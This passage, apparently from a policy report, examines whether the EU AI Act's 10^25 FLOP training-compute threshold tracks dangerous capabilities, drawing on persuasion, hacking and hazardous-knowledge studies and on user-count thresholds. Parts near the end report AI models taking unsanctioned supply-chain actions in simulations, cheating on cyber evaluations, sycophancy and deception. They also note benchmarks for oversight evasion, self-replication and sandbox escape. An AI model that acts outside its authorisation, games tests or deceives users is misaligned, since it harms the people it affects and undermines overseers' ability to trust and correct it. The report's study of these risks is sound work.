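GPT-5 seems to be a similar case, since it scored 12 points more than GPT-4.5 with about a sixth of the compute. But this comparison is less certain, because Epoch labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative and in mid-2025 listed GPT-4.5 at only 6.4 × 10^25, about the same as GPT-5. Both models are far enough above the line that the uncertainty does not affect how the law sorts them.

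### False negatives and false positives

Whether the 10^25 line misclassifies a model depends on how one reads "match or exceed the most advanced models". On a strict reading, each model is compared with the leading model at the time of its release, and most of the low-compute models fall short. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out a day after GPT-5.5 Pro and scored almost 12 points lower, so excluding it would be correct. R1 is the clearest false negative in the table, because it was only three points behind the leader, OpenAI's o1. GPT-4.5 and Mistral Large look like false positives. Each was about five points behind the leader, and Mistral Large now scores well below many models trained with less compute.

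Another test is whether the law treats equally capable models alike. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores practically the same as GPT-5, yet only GPT-5 is above the line. By this test, R1, gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5 and V4-Pro are false negatives, since each performs at least as well as GPT-4.5, which the threshold captures.

A slightly larger sample gives an idea of how much the definition matters. It has 22 model versions released since January 2025 for which Epoch's table has both a compute estimate and a score. Six are above 10^25 FLOP and 16 are below.

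| Definition of an advanced model | Advanced models | Flagged by the threshold | Other models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 3 points of the leader at release | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Within 5 points of the leader at release | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Within 6 points of the leader at release | 11 | 6 | 0 |
| At least as able as GPT-4.5 | 18 | 6 | 0 |

Sensitivity ranges from 75% under the strictest definition to 33% under the loosest. The exact percentages mean little because there are so few models and each score is uncertain by several points. The sample is also biased against the threshold, because developers of open-weight models publish more about their training, which lets outsiders estimate their compute. Epoch's table has no estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which very probably exceed 10^25 FLOP and would raise the sensitivity if included.

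The threshold therefore seems reasonably good at catching the few leading models and poor at separating them from models that are nearly as capable. How much this matters depends on how far behind those other models are. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or eight points on the index.

Outsiders cannot tell whether GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, exceeds the 10^25 threshold, because they have no estimate of its training compute. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a model six months older.

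The index measures general ability, so these errors do not show that R1 was dangerous and should have faced extra duties, or that GPT-4.5 was harmless and should have been exempt. They still matter, even before anyone has measured harm, because the Act's presumption is about capabilities.

### What 10^25 FLOP buys over two years

A fixed line sorts models imperfectly because the same amount of compute can produce very different levels of ability, as two models close to the threshold show.

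The French company Mistral released Mistral Large in February 2024. The model used an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and scores 120.9. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released 26 months later, used slightly less compute, 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, but scores 149.7. That gap of almost 29 points is larger than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The top of Epoch's uncertainty range for Mistral Large is 19 points below the bottom of its range for V4-Pro.

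Starting from Mistral Large may overstate the gain, since the model was weak for its compute even when it was new. Meta's Llama 3 70B, released in April 2024 and trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, scores a little higher, at 122.5. The gain from Llama 3 70B is still 27 points in two years, with only about a fifth more compute.

Over the same 26 months, the highest score of any released model rose by about 35 points, from GPT-4's 125.8 to GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.3. Models near the line gained about four-fifths as much. A developer using 10^25 FLOP in April 2026 could match the leading model of the previous August, but not the leading models of that April. The frontier has risen since then, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026.

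The same change can also be measured as the fall in compute needed for a fixed ability. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Fifteen months later, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored within half a point of it using 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, a seventh as much. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi-4 had scored five points higher than GPT-4 with less than a twentieth of its compute. These comparisons imply that the compute needed fell about five- or sixfold a year.

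That is faster than the rate Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found in their study of language models up to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given prediction error halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. The two results measure different things, since prediction error mostly reflects pre-training, while benchmark scores also improve with later stages of training. Selecting the most efficient later models also exaggerates the trend. A range of three- to sixfold a year is probably a fair summary, with a lot of uncertainty in both directions.

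Progress may now be even faster. METR, an independent evaluator, examined internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

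METR's figure does not directly measure efficiency, because it is an overall rate of improvement that includes the effect of extra compute. But AI that speeds up research should also speed up the search for more efficient training methods. If the halving time fell from eight months to four, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability would drop eightfold a year, and any fixed compute threshold would go out of date sooner.

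### Why the relation between compute and ability drifts

Better training methods are one reason. Developers find designs that learn more from each token, and they choose and clean their data more carefully. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a base model that performs about as well as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, although it activates far fewer parameters per token. DeepSeek attributes part of the result to better data curation. Such improvements can let a model need less compute without losing any ability that might concern a regulator.

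Distillation also lowers the compute a developer needs. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released smaller models made by training existing Alibaba and Meta models on R1's outputs. Microsoft trained Phi-4 in large part on synthetic text, some of it written by larger models. The Commission's guidelines don't count the larger model's training compute toward the smaller model's total, so distillation can produce capable models far below the line for as long as someone is training larger ones.

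Post-training, the stage after pre-training, has become more important too. According to Epoch's estimates, DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 with about 6% more compute, and the score rose by almost seven points. GPT-4.5 used more than 100 times as much compute as V3 and scored less than five points higher. By December 2025, DeepSeek had built on V3 to produce V3.2, which scored 146.6 with 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly 14 points more than V3 for about 27% more compute.

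Z.ai has also improved a model through post-training. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company said that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". Such an update adds only a little to total training compute, so if the base model was well below the 10^25 line, the improved model probably would be too.

Much of this post-training goes into reasoning models, which shift some of the compute from training to inference. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. The AI Act's count leaves out inference compute, so two models with the same count can differ greatly in what they do for a user who pays for longer reasoning. The same model can also differ greatly between two reasoning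 settings.

Erben and colleagues conclude that, for these reasons, the correlation between pre-training compute and capabilities has weakened. They acknowledge that the field is changing quickly, and write that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

### Why cumulative compute is hard to count

The Act's threshold applies to the "cumulative" computation used for training. This is easy to interpret for a model with one long training run, but newer methods make it harder to say where training begins and ends.

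In self-play, a model generates its own training data, as game-playing systems like AlphaZero did. Most of the computation then goes into running the model, even though the purpose is to train it. It is therefore unclear whether this computation, or the computation used to generate synthetic data, should count as training compute. Erben and colleagues suggest counting by default all computation that directly contributes to changes in the released model's parameters, with specific exclusions based on clear criteria. The Commission's guidelines take a similar approach.

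For a model near the line, the way compute is counted can decide which side it falls on. The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 3% below the threshold, which implies about 33 trillion training tokens for a model with 49 billion active parameters. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes six more. If the estimate covers only pre-training, DeepSeek would therefore cross the line by generating and then training on roughly 0.8 trillion tokens, about 2% of the original amount. Even without those extra tokens, the 30% error that the Commission accepts would be enough to put the model on either side.

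Frequent updates also make it hard to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. V3, R1 and their later versions all descend from one base model. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts only new training runs, so it treats V3 and R1 as a single model, but it notes that some policies might count each released version separately.

Independent researchers who want to check the threshold also have very little information. At the time of their study, DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models Erben and colleagues knew of that had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. Unlike regulators, independent researchers cannot demand such records.

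When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to infer another model's compute from its scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, its estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. In one case, it estimated 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that had used 1.0 × 10^24.

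Estimates of this kind are useful for making lists, but they can't help validate the threshold. They assume that compute and ability go together, so using them to test that assumption would be circular. The two estimates for GPT-4.5 show what can go wrong. The older one, apparently inferred from the model's scores, is about a sixth of the newer one, as one would expect if the model performed poorly for its compute.

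### How many models are above the line

As of mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It searched the largest developers' recent releases, the top of several leaderboards and the most downloaded large models. It found another 22 models that it thought were probably below the line but could not confidently rule out. Epoch labels only nine of the 33 estimates "high-precision", and three of the 33 models generate video rather than text. The number must be higher now, because frontier training runs keep growing. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models were expected to cross the line in the coming months.

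Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will have exceeded 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and that 45 to 148 will have exceeded 10^26. Both ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

Their method has three steps:

1. They project the total computation used for AI, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year.
2. They assign 40% of it to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that.
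3. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for instance, about 90% of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

The number of regulated models could be lower or higher than the forecast. Kumar and Manning point out that some of these models will never reach the EU market and that video generators may not count as general-purpose. However, firms that modify a large model may take on duties of their own. The data also cover only notable models, such as those that are highly cited, widely used or expensive to train, so the true number above the line could be larger.

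Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would only delay the growth in the number of models above it. In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast about 10 notable models above that level by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its conservative scenario, in which investment levels off, gives 61 models by 2030, and its aggressive scenario gives 528.

### Raising the line or tying it to the frontier

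Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators use compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They advise against using them to track a particular capability level over time, since better algorithms make that harder every year. 10^25 FLOP is now much too low to single out 10 to 20 models. The obvious candidate to replace it is 10^26, which California already uses. By Epoch's forecast, that threshold would have identified roughly the right number of models during 2026.

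A threshold of 10^26 might not pick out the right models. If Epoch's estimates are correct, it would flag only three of the 22 models in the sample above: GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4. Of these, only Grok 4 was within five points of the leader at release. GPT-5, which led the index when it came out, would fall below the line at 6.6 × 10^25. That estimate is speculative, but the problem is general. Raising the threshold reduces the number of models a regulator must examine, but it first excludes those that get the most ability out of their compute.

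Another option is a threshold that moves with the frontier, such as one covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that this rule would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028, with a plausible range of 6 to 35, so regulators could plan for a stable workload. The rule would also fit the Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities.

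A moving line also has drawbacks. A developer would need to know how much compute its competitors had used, which they often keep secret. In a summary of its data, Epoch AI names Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but this estimate too is speculative. A tenth of that would put the line at 5 × 10^25, just low enough to include GPT-5. If another company then trained a model with 7 × 10^26 FLOP, the line would rise to 7 × 10^25 and GPT-5 would drop out, even though GPT-5 itself had not changed.

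The more basic disagreement is over the threshold's purpose. A threshold meant to track the leading developers has to rise about as fast as frontier training compute, which Epoch AI puts at fivefold a year. One meant to catch every model with a certain level of ability has to fall as the compute needed to reach that ability falls, at three- to sixfold a year. Starting from 10^25 FLOP, after two years the first threshold would be about 2.5 × 10^26 and the second between about 3 × 10^23 and 10^24, a difference of several hundredfold.

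Regulators would want the rising line if their main worry is new abilities that nobody has learned to control, and the falling one if a given ability stays dangerous however many models have it. A line fixed at 10^25 serves neither purpose for long, because it gradually takes in models that are no longer advanced, while models below it reach abilities that were at the frontier a year earlier.

Lowering the threshold over time would also make it harder to enforce, because it would cover more and more models from smaller developers. This is partly why reform proposals concentrate on the frontier. A regulator who adopts them has to use something other than compute, such as direct tests of ability, to find dangerous models below the frontier.

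### What the Commission has done

Article 51(3) of the Act provides for the Commission to update the threshold, along with the benchmarks and indicators that supplement it, as technology develops. In early 2026 the Commission seemed to be planning a review of the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note, seen by the news service MLex, listed the review among the year's priorities. The note gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, which would have been one way to deal with capable models below the threshold.

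By April, the Commission had not committed to an update. Bertuzzi described the issue as an early test of whether the Act can keep up with the market while remaining predictable for companies. On 27 July 2026, the Commission's page on Article 51 still gave the figure as 10^25.

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect a few days later. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had called for active use of these powers, wants regulators to focus on the few providers with the most capable models (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

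The Commission can partly do this without changing the threshold, by choosing which providers to investigate first and by accepting well-supported arguments that a model above the line is no longer advanced. For a capable model below the line, such as Kimi K2.5 on current estimates, the Commission itself has to make the case for designation.

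## Experiments and tests of dangerous abilities

General ability is only a rough guide to whether a model can do serious harm. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) lists four risks that providers were always to assess under a draft of the EU's Code of Practice, a guide to complying with the AI Act. The four risks are hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control over a model.

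To find out whether more compute increases these risks, researchers would ideally train similar models with different amounts of compute and measure the same dangerous ability in each. They have come close to doing this for persuasion. For hacking, they have good measurements of ability, but developers have not disclosed how much compute they used to train the models. For biology and harmful tendencies, the evidence on compute is mostly correlations across existing models.

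### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models in three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a model for up to ten turns, and then rated it again. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues. They measured persuasion as the difference in average final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

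Training compute in this study ranged from about 7 × 10^21 FLOP for the smallest model to an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok 3. To control for post-training, the main confounding factor, Hackenburg and colleagues took open-weight Qwen and Llama models of many sizes and fine-tuned most of them on the same 100,000 example conversations, so that the models differed mainly in their pre-training.

Across all models, ten times the compute made a model 1.59 percentage points more persuasive, with a 95% interval of 1.07 to 2.13. Among models with identical post-training, the gain was 1.83 points. Among models that their developers had post-trained, such as GPT-4o and Grok 3, it was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so the data are consistent with no effect. This last group matters most for a compute threshold because it contains the commercial models that the threshold is meant to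 cover.

The study also measured what developers and users can gain without a larger model. The last column below shows how much extra training compute would produce the same gain, based on the overall estimate of 1.59 points.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.59 | 10-fold |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.50 | About 160-fold |
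| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply | 2.32 | About 29-fold |
| A prompt to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 | About 28-fold |
| Giving the model personal information about the user | 0.43 | About 2-fold |

The 3.50 points are the difference in persuasiveness between two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, that apparently had the same pre-training compute. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, although those models used an estimated 5 and 12 times as much compute. This was the largest post-training gain in the study, so developers can usually expect less. When Hackenburg and colleagues used a second model to pick replies for commercial models, the average gain was 0.63 points. Persuasiveness also rises slowly with compute. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, the overall estimate implies a gain of about 1.1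 points a year.

The picking method shows how a compute threshold can miss a persuasive system. At each turn, the main model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a reward model, trained on earlier conversations to predict changes of opinion, chose one. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B took about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, less than a tenth of the EU threshold, while GPT-4o took an estimated 3.8 × 10^25.

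The small model's reward model was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, a large model, so someone without access to such a model might get a smaller gain. Generating a dozen replies for every one sent also takes more inference compute, which the legal count does not include.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found a likely reason why training and prompting matter so much. The models were most persuasive when their replies contained many checkable claims, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions. A developer can train a model to make more claims, or a user can ask it to, without making the model larger. The most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. About 30% of the claims made under that combination were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

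Some of the apparent effect of compute in this experiment could reflect differences between model families. Hackenburg and colleagues did not train the base models themselves, and among the models with the common post-training, the largest came from the Llama family while most of the smaller ones came from Qwen. Even if the estimated effect of compute is exactly right, a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would be only about 0.14 points more persuasive than one trained with 9 × 10^24.

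AI models can now out-persuade expert humans in written conversation, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). This result is a reason to take AI persuasion seriously as a hazard, but comparing models with humans cannot show how much of the ability comes from compute.

### Hacking

AI models' hacking ability has risen quickly. AISI measures it with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must break into. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range simulating a small, weakly defended company. AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest range by December.

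Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger defences than the April range, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. A model starts with a connection to the network but no login details, and it must take administrative control of the research division's Windows computers. AISI gave the models this goal and no other guidance. The table combines figures from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

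| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Another test of two of the same models shows a more gradual improvement than these results, which look like the sudden jump that would justify a sharp legal line. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 hacking challenges (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%). That increase is large, but much smaller than a rise from never to always. A cyber range counts only complete break-ins, which can make steady progress look like a sudden jump.

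OpenAI has not disclosed the training compute of any of these models. GPT-6 Astra may have used far more than GPT-5.6 Sol, or OpenAI may have improved post-training or trained the model more heavily on security tasks. The results therefore show that ability rose between models, but not that more compute caused the rise. They also cannot show how well the threshold separates dangerous models from harmless ones, because all three models are very probably far above 10^25 FLOP.

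AISI, however, has found in experiments that letting AI agents use more computation during a test (inference compute) changed their measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and how fast the frontier appeared to advance. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens. A regulator who knew only a model's training compute would not know its inference compute, which is known to affect hacking performance.

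Claude Mythos Preview is another case of a large jump with an unknown cause. Anthropic restricted access to the model in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one score, much as Epoch AI does for general ability. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI plotted the scores against release date, so the analysis does not show whether Mythos Preview was also ahead of what its compute would predict.

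The score mostly measures how well models exploit known flaws in software. Epoch AI found less evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, which is very heavily audited, received five reports from Mythos Preview, of which one was a minor flaw and four were false alarms. AISLE, a startup, says that even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used to show what Mythos Preview could find. If so, a compute threshold would be a poor guide to a model's ability to find flaws.

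Commentators disagree about how much of the jump came from scale. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos is roughly what one would expect given the time that had passed and developers' renewed ability to make models larger. The blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) suggests that Mythos was probably the first model to go through serious reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) aimed at these skills. A compute threshold would have given some warning of the jump on the first view, but much less on the second.

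Neither side has the training records that would settle the question. Epoch AI found that an early internal version of one model was very close to GPT-5.5, while the version released in April was much stronger. This fits the second view slightly better, because it means that much of the ability came late in training. But the early version may also have had much less total compute.

Tests of open-weight models are more useful for judging the compute threshold, since outsiders can estimate the training compute of some of them. According to AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are about as good at hacking as the leading closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is just below the EU threshold by the best available estimate, so a model below the threshold can apparently be only months behind the leading closed models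 at hacking. But this is only one model, and it may be above the threshold.

Open-weight developers might take longer to match the next jump in ability. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether they will reproduce the gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted by Help Net Security, expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. If any of them falls below the threshold, the threshold will have missed a model with a plainly dangerous ability.

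### Biological and chemical knowledge

The strongest correlations between compute and a dangerous ability come from tests of hazardous knowledge. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested 26 chat models on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of questions about knowledge that could help someone cause harm, and had compute figures for 21 of them. Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, on a scale from −1 to 1. The rank correlation between training compute and hazardous knowledge was 0.91 for biology, 0.83 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity.

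These results support the basic idea behind a compute threshold, because hazardous knowledge seems to grow with compute much as other knowledge does. The biology scores had a correlation of 0.88 with general ability, about the same as their correlation with compute.

But the wide range of model sizes made a high correlation easy to get. The sample includes Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 70B, whose training compute differs by a factor of almost 900 according to Hackenburg and colleagues' figures. A regulator mostly needs to compare models that are much closer in compute. If the relationship were a straight line and the spread in compute were a third as wide, a correlation of 0.91 would fall to about 0.59. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, before reasoning models became common.

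Developers can also change what a model knows, without changing its training compute much, by choosing its training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models for safety was effective and selective, although fine-tuning might undo it. Two biological models trained with nearly the same compute can therefore differ greatly in dangerous abilities, and that difference may disappear if the filtered model is released and then fine-tuned.

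A model that answers questions correctly may not help someone carry out a task. Human-uplift trials measure that help by giving the same task to people with and without access to a model and comparing how well they do. To test the compute threshold, a trial would also have to compare models trained with different amounts of compute. Otherwise it could show that a particular model is dangerous without showing whether its training compute is the reason. Ren and colleagues' correlations are for knowledge alone, so they don't show how compute relates to practical help with a weapon.

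### Harmful tendencies

A model can also be dangerous because of how it tends to behave, for example if it flatters users, deceives them or takes unauthorized actions. Ren and colleagues compared compute with several measures of such behaviour. In the table, a positive correlation means that models with more compute behaved better.

| Test | What counts as good behaviour | Correlation with compute |
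|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 0.83 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally when making decisions | 0.34 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Not preferring stereotyped statements | 0.03 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to bypass safety training | −0.15 |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Not guessing on the basis of stereotypes | −0.18 |
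| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

With 21 models, a correlation smaller than about 0.43 in either direction could easily be due to chance. The three clear results are that models with more compute repeated fewer misconceptions and were better at recognizing moral considerations, but were more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests like the first two measure what a model knows, while the sycophancy test measures what it is inclined to do. They concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied mostly tracked general ability and compute, so a developer could present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety, which they called "safetywashing".

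Later evidence suggests that whether larger models are more truthful depends on post-training. In the persuasion experiments, larger models made more accurate claims when all had the same post-training, which agrees with Ren and colleagues' result. But this pattern did not hold among commercial models. GPT-4.5 made inaccurate claims more than 30% of the time in one experiment, about as often as the small Llama 3.1 8B. The much smaller GPT-3.5, more than two years older, had an error rate about 13 percentage points lower than GPT-4.5's. The post-training that made GPT-4o more persuasive also reduced its share of accurate claims by 12.5 percentage points.

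In April 2026, AISI reported that the phrasing of a user's input also affects how sycophantic a model is. A correlation based on one set of questions may therefore not hold for another, and the −0.67 figure describes how 2024 models responded to a particular test.

Researchers have also tested whether newer models are more likely to take harmful actions on their own, with conflicting results. In September 2026, AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks reach a target by tampering with software it relies on. But OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorized limits.

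Both findings could be correct. OpenAI and AISI used different simulated situations, and a model could stay within its limits more often in most of them but less often in one. Earlier models may also have attempted fewer attacks partly because they were less able to carry them out. Neither comparison isolates the effect of compute, because the models also differ in their post-training.

Vanschoren cites OpenDeception, a benchmark that tests models for deception in scenarios such as telephone fraud and emotional manipulation. The models showed deceptive intentions, and succeeded in deceiving, at high rates. This shows that the tendency exists, but not how it changes with compute. The other tendencies change in different directions as compute increases, so they do not indicate how deception would change.

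The number of users doesn't make a model more or less sycophantic, so a user-count threshold indicates, at most, how many people the model's sycophancy could affect.

### What existing benchmarks leave untested

These results cover only abilities that someone has found a way to test. The gaps in testing are especially large for loss of control. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) collected 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks and used a language model to match each one to the abilities and tendencies listed in the Code of Practice. They checked the method against a sample of 597 questions labelled by human experts.

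On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned models' tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None of the questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or developing AI autonomously. A study could therefore find a very strong correlation between compute and scores on these six benchmarks and still provide no evidence about those three abilities.

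The zero is less alarming than it sounds, because the six benchmarks are mostly general tests. About 59% of the questions come from MMLU, an academic knowledge test, and 30% from a test of social bias. Prandi and colleagues left out programming tests such as HumanEval, and their selection did not include SecureBio, a biology test that both OpenAI and Anthropic use. AISI has also built tests for some of the missing abilities. RepliBench, from April 2025, measures whether models can replicate themselves, and SandboxEscapeBench measures whether they can break out of the closed environments in which people run them. Researchers do not usually compare results from these tests with compute.

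Vanschoren reached a similar conclusion by reviewing safety benchmarks. The report describes cybersecurity tests as quite mature, but tests for manipulation and loss of control as at an early stage. It cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations and notes that many cover only a narrow topic or use questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. Much safety research has also focused on harmful content, whereas the Code of Practice puts more weight on misuse and security.

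Even a good test can give a misleading score. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. If a model gets the right result by an unintended shortcut, its score may overstate the ability the test was designed to measure. Researchers who compare such scores with training compute may partly be measuring how good large models are at cheating.

Because a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous, Vanschoren recommends using safety benchmarks alongside tests of general ability. Vanschoren would limit costs by first giving every model a cheap test of general ability, along with checks for manipulation and loss of control. Only models that did well on the general test, or that developers intend for high-risk uses, would then take expensive tests for hacking and weapons.

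This would be a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but like the Act's testing duties, it would leave most weaker models without weapons tests. Regulators could reduce this gap by running the full set of tests on a random sample of those models.

### From test results to harm

AISI ran the Zero Energy tests under conditions that favoured the attacker. It switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could do with the models. The network had automatic protection but no security team to detect and respond to intrusions. A setup error also let the models reach protected internal systems from the start. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike those of most real organizations.

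Other conditions made the test harder than a real attack might be. The models worked alone, but a criminal could guide them, spend more money or give them better tools. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which may be the more urgent danger.

Haigh warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, given the weak security his agency often sees. So a model that is dangerous to one company may be harmless to a better-defended one, and neither training compute nor a test score can show which companies are at risk.

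Defenders can also use these abilities to find and repair flaws that attackers could otherwise exploit. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies so they could secure their software. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws reported by 21 organizations was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Part of the increase probably came from extra spending on the search, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits.

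The persuasion experiments measured changes in real people's opinions, and between 36% and 42% of the original change remained a month after participants talked to GPT-4o. But the participants had agreed to take part in a paid study, and the average conversation lasted nine minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have such long and demanding political discussions in everyday life. A model's effect on public opinion therefore depends heavily on how many people talk to it and for how long, which training compute does not measure.

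## Why wide use might create systemic risk, and how use is counted

Röttger and colleagues argue for counting users because chat assistants influence what information people see and how they understand it. A model that always answers questions about AI regulation with arguments against it may sway only a few of its users. But if millions of people use it, small effects like this could together shift what a whole society believes.

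Their other examples are a model that reinforces gender stereotypes in creative writing, one that favours American cultural norms, and one that gives misleading answers about climate change. A model can do any of this without having dangerous abilities or users with bad intentions. Any reasonably capable language model can be biased, so a weak model with many users could create this risk while a stronger one with few users does not.

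Röttger and colleagues write that reach alone "does not plausibly cause catastrophes", and they expect its risks to be less severe than those of frontier capabilities. However, they believe the risks from reach are "almost certainly materialising right now". They infer this from how widely people already use the models, and cite no measurements of harm. They also adopt the AI Act's assumption that systemic risk increases with reach, without testing it.

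The Act is ambiguous about whether reach is enough to create systemic risk. Recital 111 treats a significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, but the Act's definition of systemic risk covers only risks specific to those capabilities. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) criticize this definition in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* because they see no clear reason why large-scale manipulation or discrimination should be systemic only when the most advanced models cause it.

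### Harm that adds up

In the simplest version of this theory, harm is proportional to the number of users:

total effect = number of users × average effect per user

This formula, like the relationship between compute and prediction error, gives no reason to set a legal threshold at any particular number. By this formula, a model with 10.1 million users does only about 2% more harm than an equally biased model with 9.9 million.

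A user count also leaves out the average effect per user. Suppose one model shifts the opinions of its 10 million users by an average of 0.1 points on a 100-point scale, and another shifts the opinions of its 2 million users by an average of 1 point. The less popular model has twice the total effect. Ranking models by number of users therefore works only if their effects per user are fairly similar.

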